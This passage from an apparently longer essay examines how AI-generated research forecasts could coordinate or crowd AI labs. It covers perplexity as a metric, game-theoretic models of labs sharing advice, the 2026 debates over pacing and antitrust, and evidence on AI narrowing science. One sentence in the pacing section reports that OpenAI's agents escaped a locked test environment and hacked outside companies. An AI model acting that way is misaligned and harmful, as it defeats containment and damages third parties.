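*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the closest thing to a common unit for AI progress. It argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's figures, although competitors could then see where it stood.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that really came next had the probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, the model's loss is

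*L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N*

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the figures but pointed out two problems: companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score, and they train on different data. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 per token, and another divides it into 200 with an average loss of 2.5. Both have a total loss of 500, so they predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix the first problem but not the second.

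Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. An industry that planned by perplexity would have recorded almost no progress in that time.

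Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters using models that anyone can download, and measured their capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading labs' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

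Feature size was an imperfect measure too, but engineers could derive other requirements from it, such as how accurately to align a chip's layers. Nobody can similarly work out what a model with a given perplexity will be able to do. In a comment that thezvi quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

Perplexity also measures pace. To rank research directions, labs would have to agree on how to compare different kinds of work, such as a new training method and a better way of examining a model's internal activity, and they have no accepted unit for that.

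### When every lab asks in private

The largest difference from the chip roadmaps is that researchers usually consult AI privately. Similar models tend to give similar advice, as when all eight attempts in Kanke's experiment began with the same mathematical check. Labs that follow such advice may make the same choice without knowing that others have.

Suppose five labs are choosing between directions A and B, and researchers at each lab would be equally likely to pick either. All five would choose A only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Now suppose each lab asks the same model, which recommends A nine times out of ten, and follows the recommendation. All five would then choose A 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

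If each lab still treats the others' choices as coin tosses, it will estimate a 6% chance that all four have joined it, when the real chance is 66%. With the costs and rewards from the earlier example of five chip suppliers, it would expect to earn less than 2 from an investment of 10 that pays off only if all five labs make it. The true expectation is about 16. All five labs could therefore work on A while none builds the shared tools that would make the work worthwhile.

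The labs would also underestimate how much competition they faced. Suppose success in A is worth 60, split equally among the labs that pursue it, and pursuing it costs each lab 15. A lab that thinks each of the others is 50% likely to choose A expects a share worth about 23. If each is actually 90% likely to choose A, the expected share is about 13, so the lab would lose money on a project that looked profitable.

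A careful lab could partly correct for this. It could ask the model the same general question a hundred times, without adding confidential data, and count how often A comes up. That would give it a rough idea of the advice its rivals were getting. But it would still not know which rivals had asked, what private results they had included in the question, or whether they had followed the answer.

If someone published the model's recommendations as an agenda, each lab would know that the others had seen them. Labs with complementary projects could then invest with more confidence, if they expected others to take the agenda seriously, and labs that preferred to avoid crowded areas could see where crowding was likely. The publisher would need a reputation for independence, because rivals might suspect an AI company of training its model to favour its own methods.

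A funder could do more than publish, because it has money and, unlike any single lab, sees everyone's applications. If 20 of 30 teams propose direction A, the funder can pay for six of them and invite the rest to try something else.

A funder that used AI only privately, to rank proposals, would also influence researchers. Applicants could run their drafts through similar models and learn what scores well. The Semiconductor Research Corporation told professors which document their proposals had to fit, but these applicants would be adapting to a standard that nobody had written down or could easily challenge.

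### Published forecasts that AI labs have acted on

The best-documented case predates today's AI advisers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that a model's loss falls predictably as developers use more computation, *C*, to train it:

*L ∝ C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%. Like the learning curve, this formula does not include time, so the date of any improvement depends on when somebody pays for the computation.

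The same paper also recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's developers cited that analysis to explain why they had trained GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessors, on relatively little text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computation. They trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, learned from more than four times as much text, and performed better.

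The pace forecast was accurate, but the direction forecast was wrong and influenced at least one major project. Correcting the error took about two years and a lab willing to pay for a large experiment.

Trends measured against the calendar look more like Moore's law. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar trend line for overall capability. Labs publicise such results, but no lab appears to have said publicly that it set a budget or deadline to stay on either line. Miller and O'Leary could read Intel's manual on capital investment, but outsiders have nothing comparable for AI companies.

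Some commentators claim that AI forecasts are self-fulfilling. Critics of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), for instance, argued that its prediction of an AI race with China could help start one. This is plausible, but the critics do not identify a decision that anyone would have made differently without the essay.

Labs have also announced dates for automating their own research. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He said it might completely fail to meet these goals. Such dates can put pressure on the company that announces them, much as a specification did on a resist maker's chemists. It is harder to show that the dates sped up rivals, which already had strong reasons to automate research.

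A company may not fully act even on its own forecast. *We are near the end of the exponential*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, covers his prediction that "a country of geniuses in a data center" is only a few years away. It also covers whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power for a company that believes this. Such caution may be reasonable, because a lab that rents data centres for the predicted year has to pay for them even if the technology arrives a year late.

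Supplier roadmaps have a clearer effect, because AI hardware depends on complementary investments that must be coordinated, as chipmaking did. In March 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, announced new generations for each year up to 2028. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said customers need the dates early because they have to arrange land, power and money two or three years ahead. Six months later OpenAI and Nvidia announced a plan to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in late 2026 on a generation of chips that was not yet on sale. The plan was only a letter of intent, but it shows OpenAI scheduling its work around a published date. However, Nvidia controls much of what it predicts, so its roadmap is closer to a company's production plan than to the ITRS.

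### Coordinating on a slower pace

Chipmakers never slowed down together, despite repeated calls to do so. In 2026 AI companies tried something similar for safety. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". OpenAI also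 supported the effort as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter made it widely known that senior people at rival companies wanted the option to slow down. It did not commit any of them to doing so, and whether common knowledge would be enough depends on the labs' incentives. Here are two possibilities, with invented payoffs to one lab:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem |
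|---|---|---|
| Both labs slow down | 10 | 10 |
| This lab continues, its rival slows down | 15 | 8 |
| This lab slows down, its rival continues | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue | 5 | 5 |

In either case, a lab that expects its rival to continue should continue too, so labs' reluctance to slow down alone doesn't show which column describes them. The cases differ when a lab is sure that its rival will slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lab should still continue, so the labs need enforcement. In the assurance problem, it should slow down too, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it values the lead, and a credible public agreement might be enough.

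In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. This would help in both cases, because a lab could check whether its rivals were keeping their word. Amodei also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

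Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to the essay on the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. The plaintiffs argue that the essay and the replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They cite the July letter as an earlier stage of the coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

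The suit's allegations are still unproven, but they expose a problem for anyone who wants to coordinate through public statements. Such statements work because competitors can see one another respond, and the plaintiffs cite those visible responses as evidence of a deal. The 1984 act that protected the chip roadmaps covered joint research, and applying it to an agreement to do less would be a stretch.

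Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said companies could begin without one. The request met opposition in Washington. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to legislate, but Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' efforts as digging a moat around their business, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

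Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that the law already gives companies more room to work together on safety than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Labs could probably agree on a shared agenda for safety research within existing law more easily than on a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

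At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What Anthropic did, and the objections

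The clearest decisions came from one company acting alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

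Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work. These steps show that competitive pressure did not prevent every unilateral delay.

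These delays may not have slowed progress much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI development to estimate their effects, with wide uncertainty. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if the industry's leaders kept to it throughout. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

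Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take years of slowdown, and that the United States could not manage this without an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving towards a cliff in fog.

Others object to who is setting the pace. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Lécuyer made a similar point about Intel's influence over the chip roadmaps, though Intel had wanted a faster schedule. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

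Amodei argues that a leading company can change its rivals' behaviour by example. In the November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did this, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, but it describes a way for labs to converge without an agreement or a published timetable.

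The difficulty of agreeing to slow down is only weak evidence about whether labs would follow a shared research direction. A lab that slows down while its rivals continue loses ground, but a lab that adopts a promising method may benefit even if no other lab does. The wish to stay ahead that would keep labs from slowing down together might therefore also lead them to follow an AI-made agenda.

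## When would following the same forecast help research, and when would it harm it?

If AI labs did follow a shared agenda, the effect on research would depend on whether their efforts were substitutes or complements. An equally accurate forecast can lower total research output if the efforts are substitutes and raise it if they are complements.

### Ten labs and two problems

Suppose ten labs each choose one of two problems. A lab that chooses problem A has a 0.20 chance of solving it, and a lab that chooses problem B has a 0.15 chance. The labs succeed or fail independently, the two solutions are equally valuable, and solving the same problem twice adds nothing. A forecaster correctly announces that A is more promising.

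If *n* labs work on A and the rest on B, the expected number of problems solved is

*S(n) = (1 − 0.8*^*n*) *+ (1 − 0.85*^(10 − *n*))

| Labs on A | Labs on B | Chance that A is solved | Chance that B is solved | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.23 |

If all ten labs follow a correct forecast, they therefore lose more than a quarter of the achievable total. The tenth lab on A adds less than 0.03, but would add 0.15 as the only lab on B. The forecast correctly identifies the best problem for a single lab, but ten labs need to know where one more lab would add the most. Putting all ten labs on A would be best only if solving A were worth at least about 5.6 times as much as solving B.

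Crowding is even more harmful if all the labs can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A is impossible with current methods, and otherwise each lab has a 0.40 chance of solving it. A single lab's chance is still 0.20, but going from five labs to ten raises the chance that at least one solves A by less than 0.04, instead of 0.22.

The labs need very little coordination to avoid this. If each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, they could expect 1.19 solutions, almost as many as with the ideal split.

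### A result that needs eight labs

Suppose the ten labs could instead build something worth 3, if a solution to A or B is worth 1. It needs eight parts, each lab can make one of them, and it is worth nothing until all eight are ready, so five labs working on it would waste their effort. Eight labs would produce more than twice the value of the best split between A and B, and the other two could still try A and B.

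Tossing coins works poorly here. The chance that at least eight of ten labs choose the joint project is about 5%, so the expected value is 0.16. If a public forecast makes each lab 90% likely to join, that chance rises to 93% and the expected value to 2.79.

Overestimating the technology can also make the joint project the worse choice. If each part has only an 80% chance of working, all eight work 17% of the time. The project and the two spare labs are then worth about 0.85 together, less than the 1.23 expected if every lab ignores the project.

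### Tools, races and replication

Research that builds shared tools, datasets and standards is most like the eight-lab project. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions AlphaFold, a program that learned from known protein structures to predict the shapes of other proteins. Many laboratories had contributed those known structures to a public database. The structures would have been much less useful in private files and incompatible formats.

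Races for a single result are more like the ten-lab example. When several companies try to patent the same compound, or several mathematicians try to prove the same theorem, the second to succeed usually adds little.

But a second success can be valuable if nobody trusts the first. Suppose a solution counts only after two labs have found it independently. The expected number of confirmed solutions is then 0.62 with all ten labs on A, but 0.43 with five on each problem. Requiring replication reverses the answer, although the labs and their chances of success are the same. Hao and colleagues accept that more overlap between researchers may help replication.

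### Why competitors crowd together

Labs that could see one another's choices would not all work on A. Suppose the labs working on a problem share the reward for solving it equally. With all ten on A, each has an expected reward of about 0.09, while a lab that moved to B would have one of 0.15. Labs would keep moving until six were on A and four on B, which is nearly the best split.

That leaves one lab too many on the more promising problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show that competition produces this kind of error much more generally. They assume a fixed number of researchers, who all know what each problem is worth. They also assume that the reward for solving a problem equals its full value to society and goes to the first to solve it or is split equally, and that each additional researcher on a problem helps less than the last.

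Their simplest example has two researchers, two periods, and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem in one period, while two together have a 1/2 chance. They can expect to produce a total of 2.55 if they start on different problems, but 2.50 if both start on the valuable one. Yet when one has chosen the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only about 0.90 from taking the less valuable one, so both start on the valuable problem.

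Part of the reason is that society can still solve a good problem later, but a researcher who waits may lose it to someone else. Switching problems can also take time and effort, and when one researcher wins a race, everyone else in it has to switch. In a version of the model where researchers cannot switch problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best allocation of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. They expect larger losses from competition when researchers can switch.

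Having everyone work on the same problem is efficient in the special case where extra researchers don't get in each other's way and can switch problems without losing time or effort. Everyone should then work on the best problem, solve it quickly and go on to the next. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, study a case like this, where the danger is that firms all start with the wrong problem because they race to make easy but less valuable discoveries. Patents and prizes may not correct this because these rewards don't depend on what the firms could have discovered instead.

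Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate this with a pandemic. Suppose a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug 6, and whichever comes second is worth half as much because the first has already reduced the need for it. Developing the vaccine first gives a total of 13, and developing the drug first gives 11. The drug is easier, however, and in their model the incentive to race for it grows in proportion to

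*(N − 1) × (λ_D × π_D − λ_V × π_V)*

where *N* is the number of firms, *λ* is how quickly a firm can expect to finish the drug (*D*) or vaccine (*V*), and *π* is the reward for finishing it first. If the drug takes half as long, the second bracket is 2 × 6 − 1 × 10 = 2, and every additional rival makes the drug more tempting.

They then fitted the model to companies' choices in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic and estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had chosen for the whole industry. Most of that gap disappears when they assume firms earn the full social value of their inventions, so racing explains only the smaller part. Their suggested remedies include research subsidies for particular projects and antitrust exemptions for joint research.

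The firms in the model already know that the vaccine is the better first project, so a shared forecast would not help by identifying it. They need a reason to act on what they know, which a forecast alone does not provide.

### Why differences between researchers matter

Researchers can also neglect a technology because it will only become useful later. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) considers a scientist who divides time between a technology that sells now and one that may replace it, such as petrol cars and electric cars. Somebody else may improve on the scientist's work on the replacement before the switch and take the reward, because the model assumes that later inventors can build on earlier work without paying for it.

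For instance, suppose the chance of the switch and the chance of being overtaken are both 50%, each improvement raises quality by 10%, and the chance of success is the square root of the share of time spent. A scientist seeking the highest reward would spend about 4% of the time on the future technology, while the best share for society would be about 11%.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is diversity among researchers. Some will work on the neglected technology anyway because they have unusual skills, enjoy unfashionable work, or are more optimistic than their colleagues that the switch is coming. In chipmaking, a few such people kept working on alternatives to mainstream silicon. If every researcher asked the same AI system when the switch would come and believed the answer, some of that diversity would disappear. This could make the neglect worse even if the system's estimate were better than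 most researchers' own.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

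The theorem needs two further conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top candidate must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm choosing second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. For some levels of accuracy, each firm then does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people in total if both used human evaluators.

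The same thing can happen with research funding. Suppose two funders choose in turn from three proposals, only one of which is good. A human reviewer ranks the good one first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. An AI system ranks it first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%.

If both funders use the AI system, they fund the first two proposals on its list, which include the good one 80% of the time. If they use separate human reviewers, the first funder picks the good proposal 50% of the time. When the first funder misses it, the second picks it from the remaining two 62.5% of the time, because the second reviewer makes different mistakes. Together they fund it 81% of the time.

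But neither funder has a reason to go back to a human reviewer. If one funder uses the AI system, the other gets the good proposal 40% of the time by also using it and 37.5% of the time by using a human reviewer.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the system ranks the good proposal first more than 62.5% of the time. But the example requires the two funders to choose different proposals. Labs can all pursue the same idea, so they also face the crowding problem.

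Raghavan later partly defended shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which rejects most of the usual objections, mainly using examples from hiring. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several equally good algorithms can pool more information than one, and may explore more. But they show that a single algorithm that combines the others can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better, though they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

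So relying on a single forecaster need not harm research. A system with data on where all ten labs were working could send five to A and five to B. Relying on it becomes harmful when it gives each lab the same answer without accounting for its answers to the others.

### Has AI made research narrower?

Hao and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that AI has narrowed research. They searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. They then mapped the papers so that similar ones lay close together, and compared how much of the map equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI study, which suggests that more people were working on the same subject separately.

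Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, so they had good reason to keep using it even if their field became narrower. Hao and colleagues think this narrowing happened mainly because AI methods work best on subjects that already have plenty of data, but they could not establish that AI caused it. Most of their evidence concerns older machine-learning tools used to analyse data, rather than chatbots used to choose research topics.

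Two 2026 studies that cover the chatbot era suggest the opposite. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Biology and medicine seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of this came from journals standardising their formats, as the researchers found when they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles.

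However, their measure may miss narrowing within a specialty, because two papers picked at random from a whole discipline would have almost nothing in common even if every laboratory in one small field switched to the same problem.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Papers also became more evenly spread across more than 3,000 topics. This suggests that scientists weren't herding, which the increase in field switching alone couldn't show because they could all have moved into the same new field.

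The study does not show that AI caused this either. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI use were already more adventurous before chatbots became common, though the gap widened afterwards. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which covers more than a million publications, associates AI-related research with greater creativity but finds that much depends on how researchers use AI.

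So far, there is no clear sign that chatbots have narrowed science as a whole. But most scientists who used them probably still chose their own topics, so this is only weak evidence that AI-chosen directions wouldn't narrow it.

### How varied are AI's ideas?

Tests of the ideas themselves are less encouraging. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same 155 research areas. The average distance between two ideas was 0.554 for AI, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for people. Ideas from two different language models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570, so labs would gain only a little variety by using different companies' models. The AI ideas were also closer than later human work to the papers the systems had started from. AI ideas were more alike than human ones in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics.

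*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 published papers with those nine models proposed when given the earlier work behind each paper. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas proposed connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ones. People more often tried to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails. The instructions may have contributed to this difference, because they told the models to look for gaps across a set of papers, which encourages connecting those papers.

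Some of the sameness may come from giving every model the same starting point. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a small test in which a model suggested one direction to each of 24 researchers, based on their backgrounds. The 24 suggestions fell into 22 distinct groups.

### Can labs ask for variety?

Labs could try to avoid similar advice by asking AI systems for something different, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. The systems in the 219,655-idea test had already been told to be original. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different companies' models still gave similar answers. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for variety mostly changed surface features of mathematics exercises and essay feedback.

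Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues had more success with ideas for products that students might buy in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026). AI ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth, but they were less varied. Combining several companies' models, asking them to reason step by step, or giving them random personas raised the variety almost to the human level. So did generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100, though the models still rarely produced some kinds of idea that people had thought of.

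Developers can also train models to propose more varied research. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to explore more freely before settling on a research idea. Its proposals became more evenly spread across seven styles of research, and its evenness score rose from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 would be perfectly even.

A simpler option for labs that only need to avoid crowding is for each to ask a model for a long list of promising directions and pick one at random, like the ten labs tossing coins. This would spread them across the list, but they would all miss any direction the model had left out, and a randomly chosen direction may suit a lab badly. A lab that cares only about its own chance of success, not about whether it shares the credit, would still choose the first item.

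AI could also make unpopular ideas easier to test. Zheng and colleagues suggest that individual scientists may lose so much less when a project fails that they can try riskier ones. Suppose each of the ten labs can now make two attempts with the resources it once needed for one. If they all make both attempts on A, they can expect 0.99 solutions, only slightly more than the earlier 0.89. If each lab tries A once and then B, the tool's second choice, they can expect 1.70 solutions while all still following the same forecast.

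The saving depends on what AI makes cheaper. Language models can already produce a thousand ideas for almost nothing, but a lab that must train a large model or run a clinical trial to test each one can still try only a few.

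## How can a forecast's influence be told apart from its accuracy?

Suppose an AI system publishes a list of 100 promising research directions, and 30 of them succeed within five years. Of 100 similar directions it considered but left out, 12 succeed. Much of this difference could be due to the list's influence rather than the system's accuracy, because labs that read the list may have put more people and money into the directions on it.

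Similarly, if funders reject a direction because the system ranked it low, it may fail for lack of money and make the ranking look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes this problem in medicine, where doctors might withhold a treatment from patients predicted to do badly. The patients then do badly, and the model still seems accurate. The paper also shows that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed the outcomes. A perfect record can therefore be a sign that a forecast had no effect. Nor does a poor record, like that of the 1994 chip roadmap, rule out influence.

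If the system always picks directions whose budgets are already growing, no amount of data can separate the effect of its recommendation from the effect of the growing budget. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem arises whenever the facts about each case fully determine the forecast. One remedy is to add some randomness to the forecasts and record them.

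### Publishing half the forecasts and sealing the rest

For research directions, an organiser can choose at random which forecasts to publish. Suppose the system names 200 directions. The organiser writes down a test of success for each, then publishes a random 100 and keeps the rest secret. Years later, judges who do not know which were published decide which succeeded.

Suppose 30 of the published directions succeed and 20 of the sealed ones do. The gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of

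*√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.06*

or about 6 points. The 95% interval runs from −2 to 22, so the gap may be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the organiser would need this many directions in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290*

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. An organisation that named 50 directions a year would need almost 12 years to collect 580. With 100 in each group, the chance of detection is about 38%. If publication raised the success rate from 20% to just 25%, each group would need about 1,090 directions. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends doing this calculation before any trial, so that partners don't waste effort on one that is too small.

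The sealed group also gives a fairer measure of accuracy, because nobody could act on those forecasts. If 30% of the published picks succeed, compared with 20% of the sealed picks and 12% of the directions that the system left out, the system's judgement accounts for 8 percentage points and publication for another 10. Someone who saw only the public record would compare 30% with 12% and credit the system's judgement with all 18.

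### Has the list added progress or only moved it?

The gap between the two success rates can still exaggerate the benefit of publishing. When labs move from sealed directions to published ones, the published success rate rises and the sealed one falls. If 25 directions in each group would have succeeded without a list, and the list changes this to 30 published and 20 sealed, the gap is 10 but the total is still 50.

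To find out whether this has happened, the organiser can pick some fields at random and publish nothing in them. These are three possible results:

| Effect of the list | Published directions | Sealed directions in the same fields | Sealed directions in fields with no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added successes | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Only moved them | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Reduced them | 30% | 20% | 28% |

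The organiser should also count successes in work that the system never picked, since labs may have left that work to follow the list.

Comparing whole fields is much less precise than comparing directions. If success rates vary across fields with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, comparing ten fields that have a list with ten that don't gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. A trial of this size would often miss the 5-point gain, from 20% to 25%, that the list in the first row produces.

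A lab can also learn what a sealed forecast says without opening it, by asking the same AI model for advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where hiding one forecaster's answer achieves little if people then ask a second forecaster the same question. Suppose private advice raises the success rate of the sealed directions from 20% to 25%. The gap between published and sealed directions would shrink to 5 points, and each group would need about 1,250 directions to detect it. The trial would then measure only what publication adds to private advice, though that may be what a funder deciding whether to publish wants to know.

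Labs might also treat a list differently because it is part of an experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from a trial with judges to argue that a trial's design can change how readily people follow an algorithm, and so distort the estimate of the algorithm's effect.

### Experiments on what researchers see

Nobody appears to have run a sealed trial of research directions, but several experiments have varied what researchers saw. In the closest of these, *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley had PhD students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. They put a random half online, held back the rest, and checked whether the wording of new chemistry papers moved closer to that of the articles.

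The articles that went online changed about one in every 300 meaningful words in related papers, mostly in less prominent journals. Papers related to them received neither more nor fewer citations than papers related to the held-back articles. Thompson and Hanley also tried 45 econometrics articles, but too few people read them for a useful test. The chemistry articles attracted more than thirty times as many views. A trial of forecasts could also fail if too few people read them, however many directions it included.

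Trials that promoted existing papers have produced mixed results. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, 2021) describes a trial with 3,200 articles, a random half of which appeared as recommended links for six months. A year later, the promoted articles had 50% more citations than the others. The paper's listed affiliations include TrendMD, the company that runs the links.

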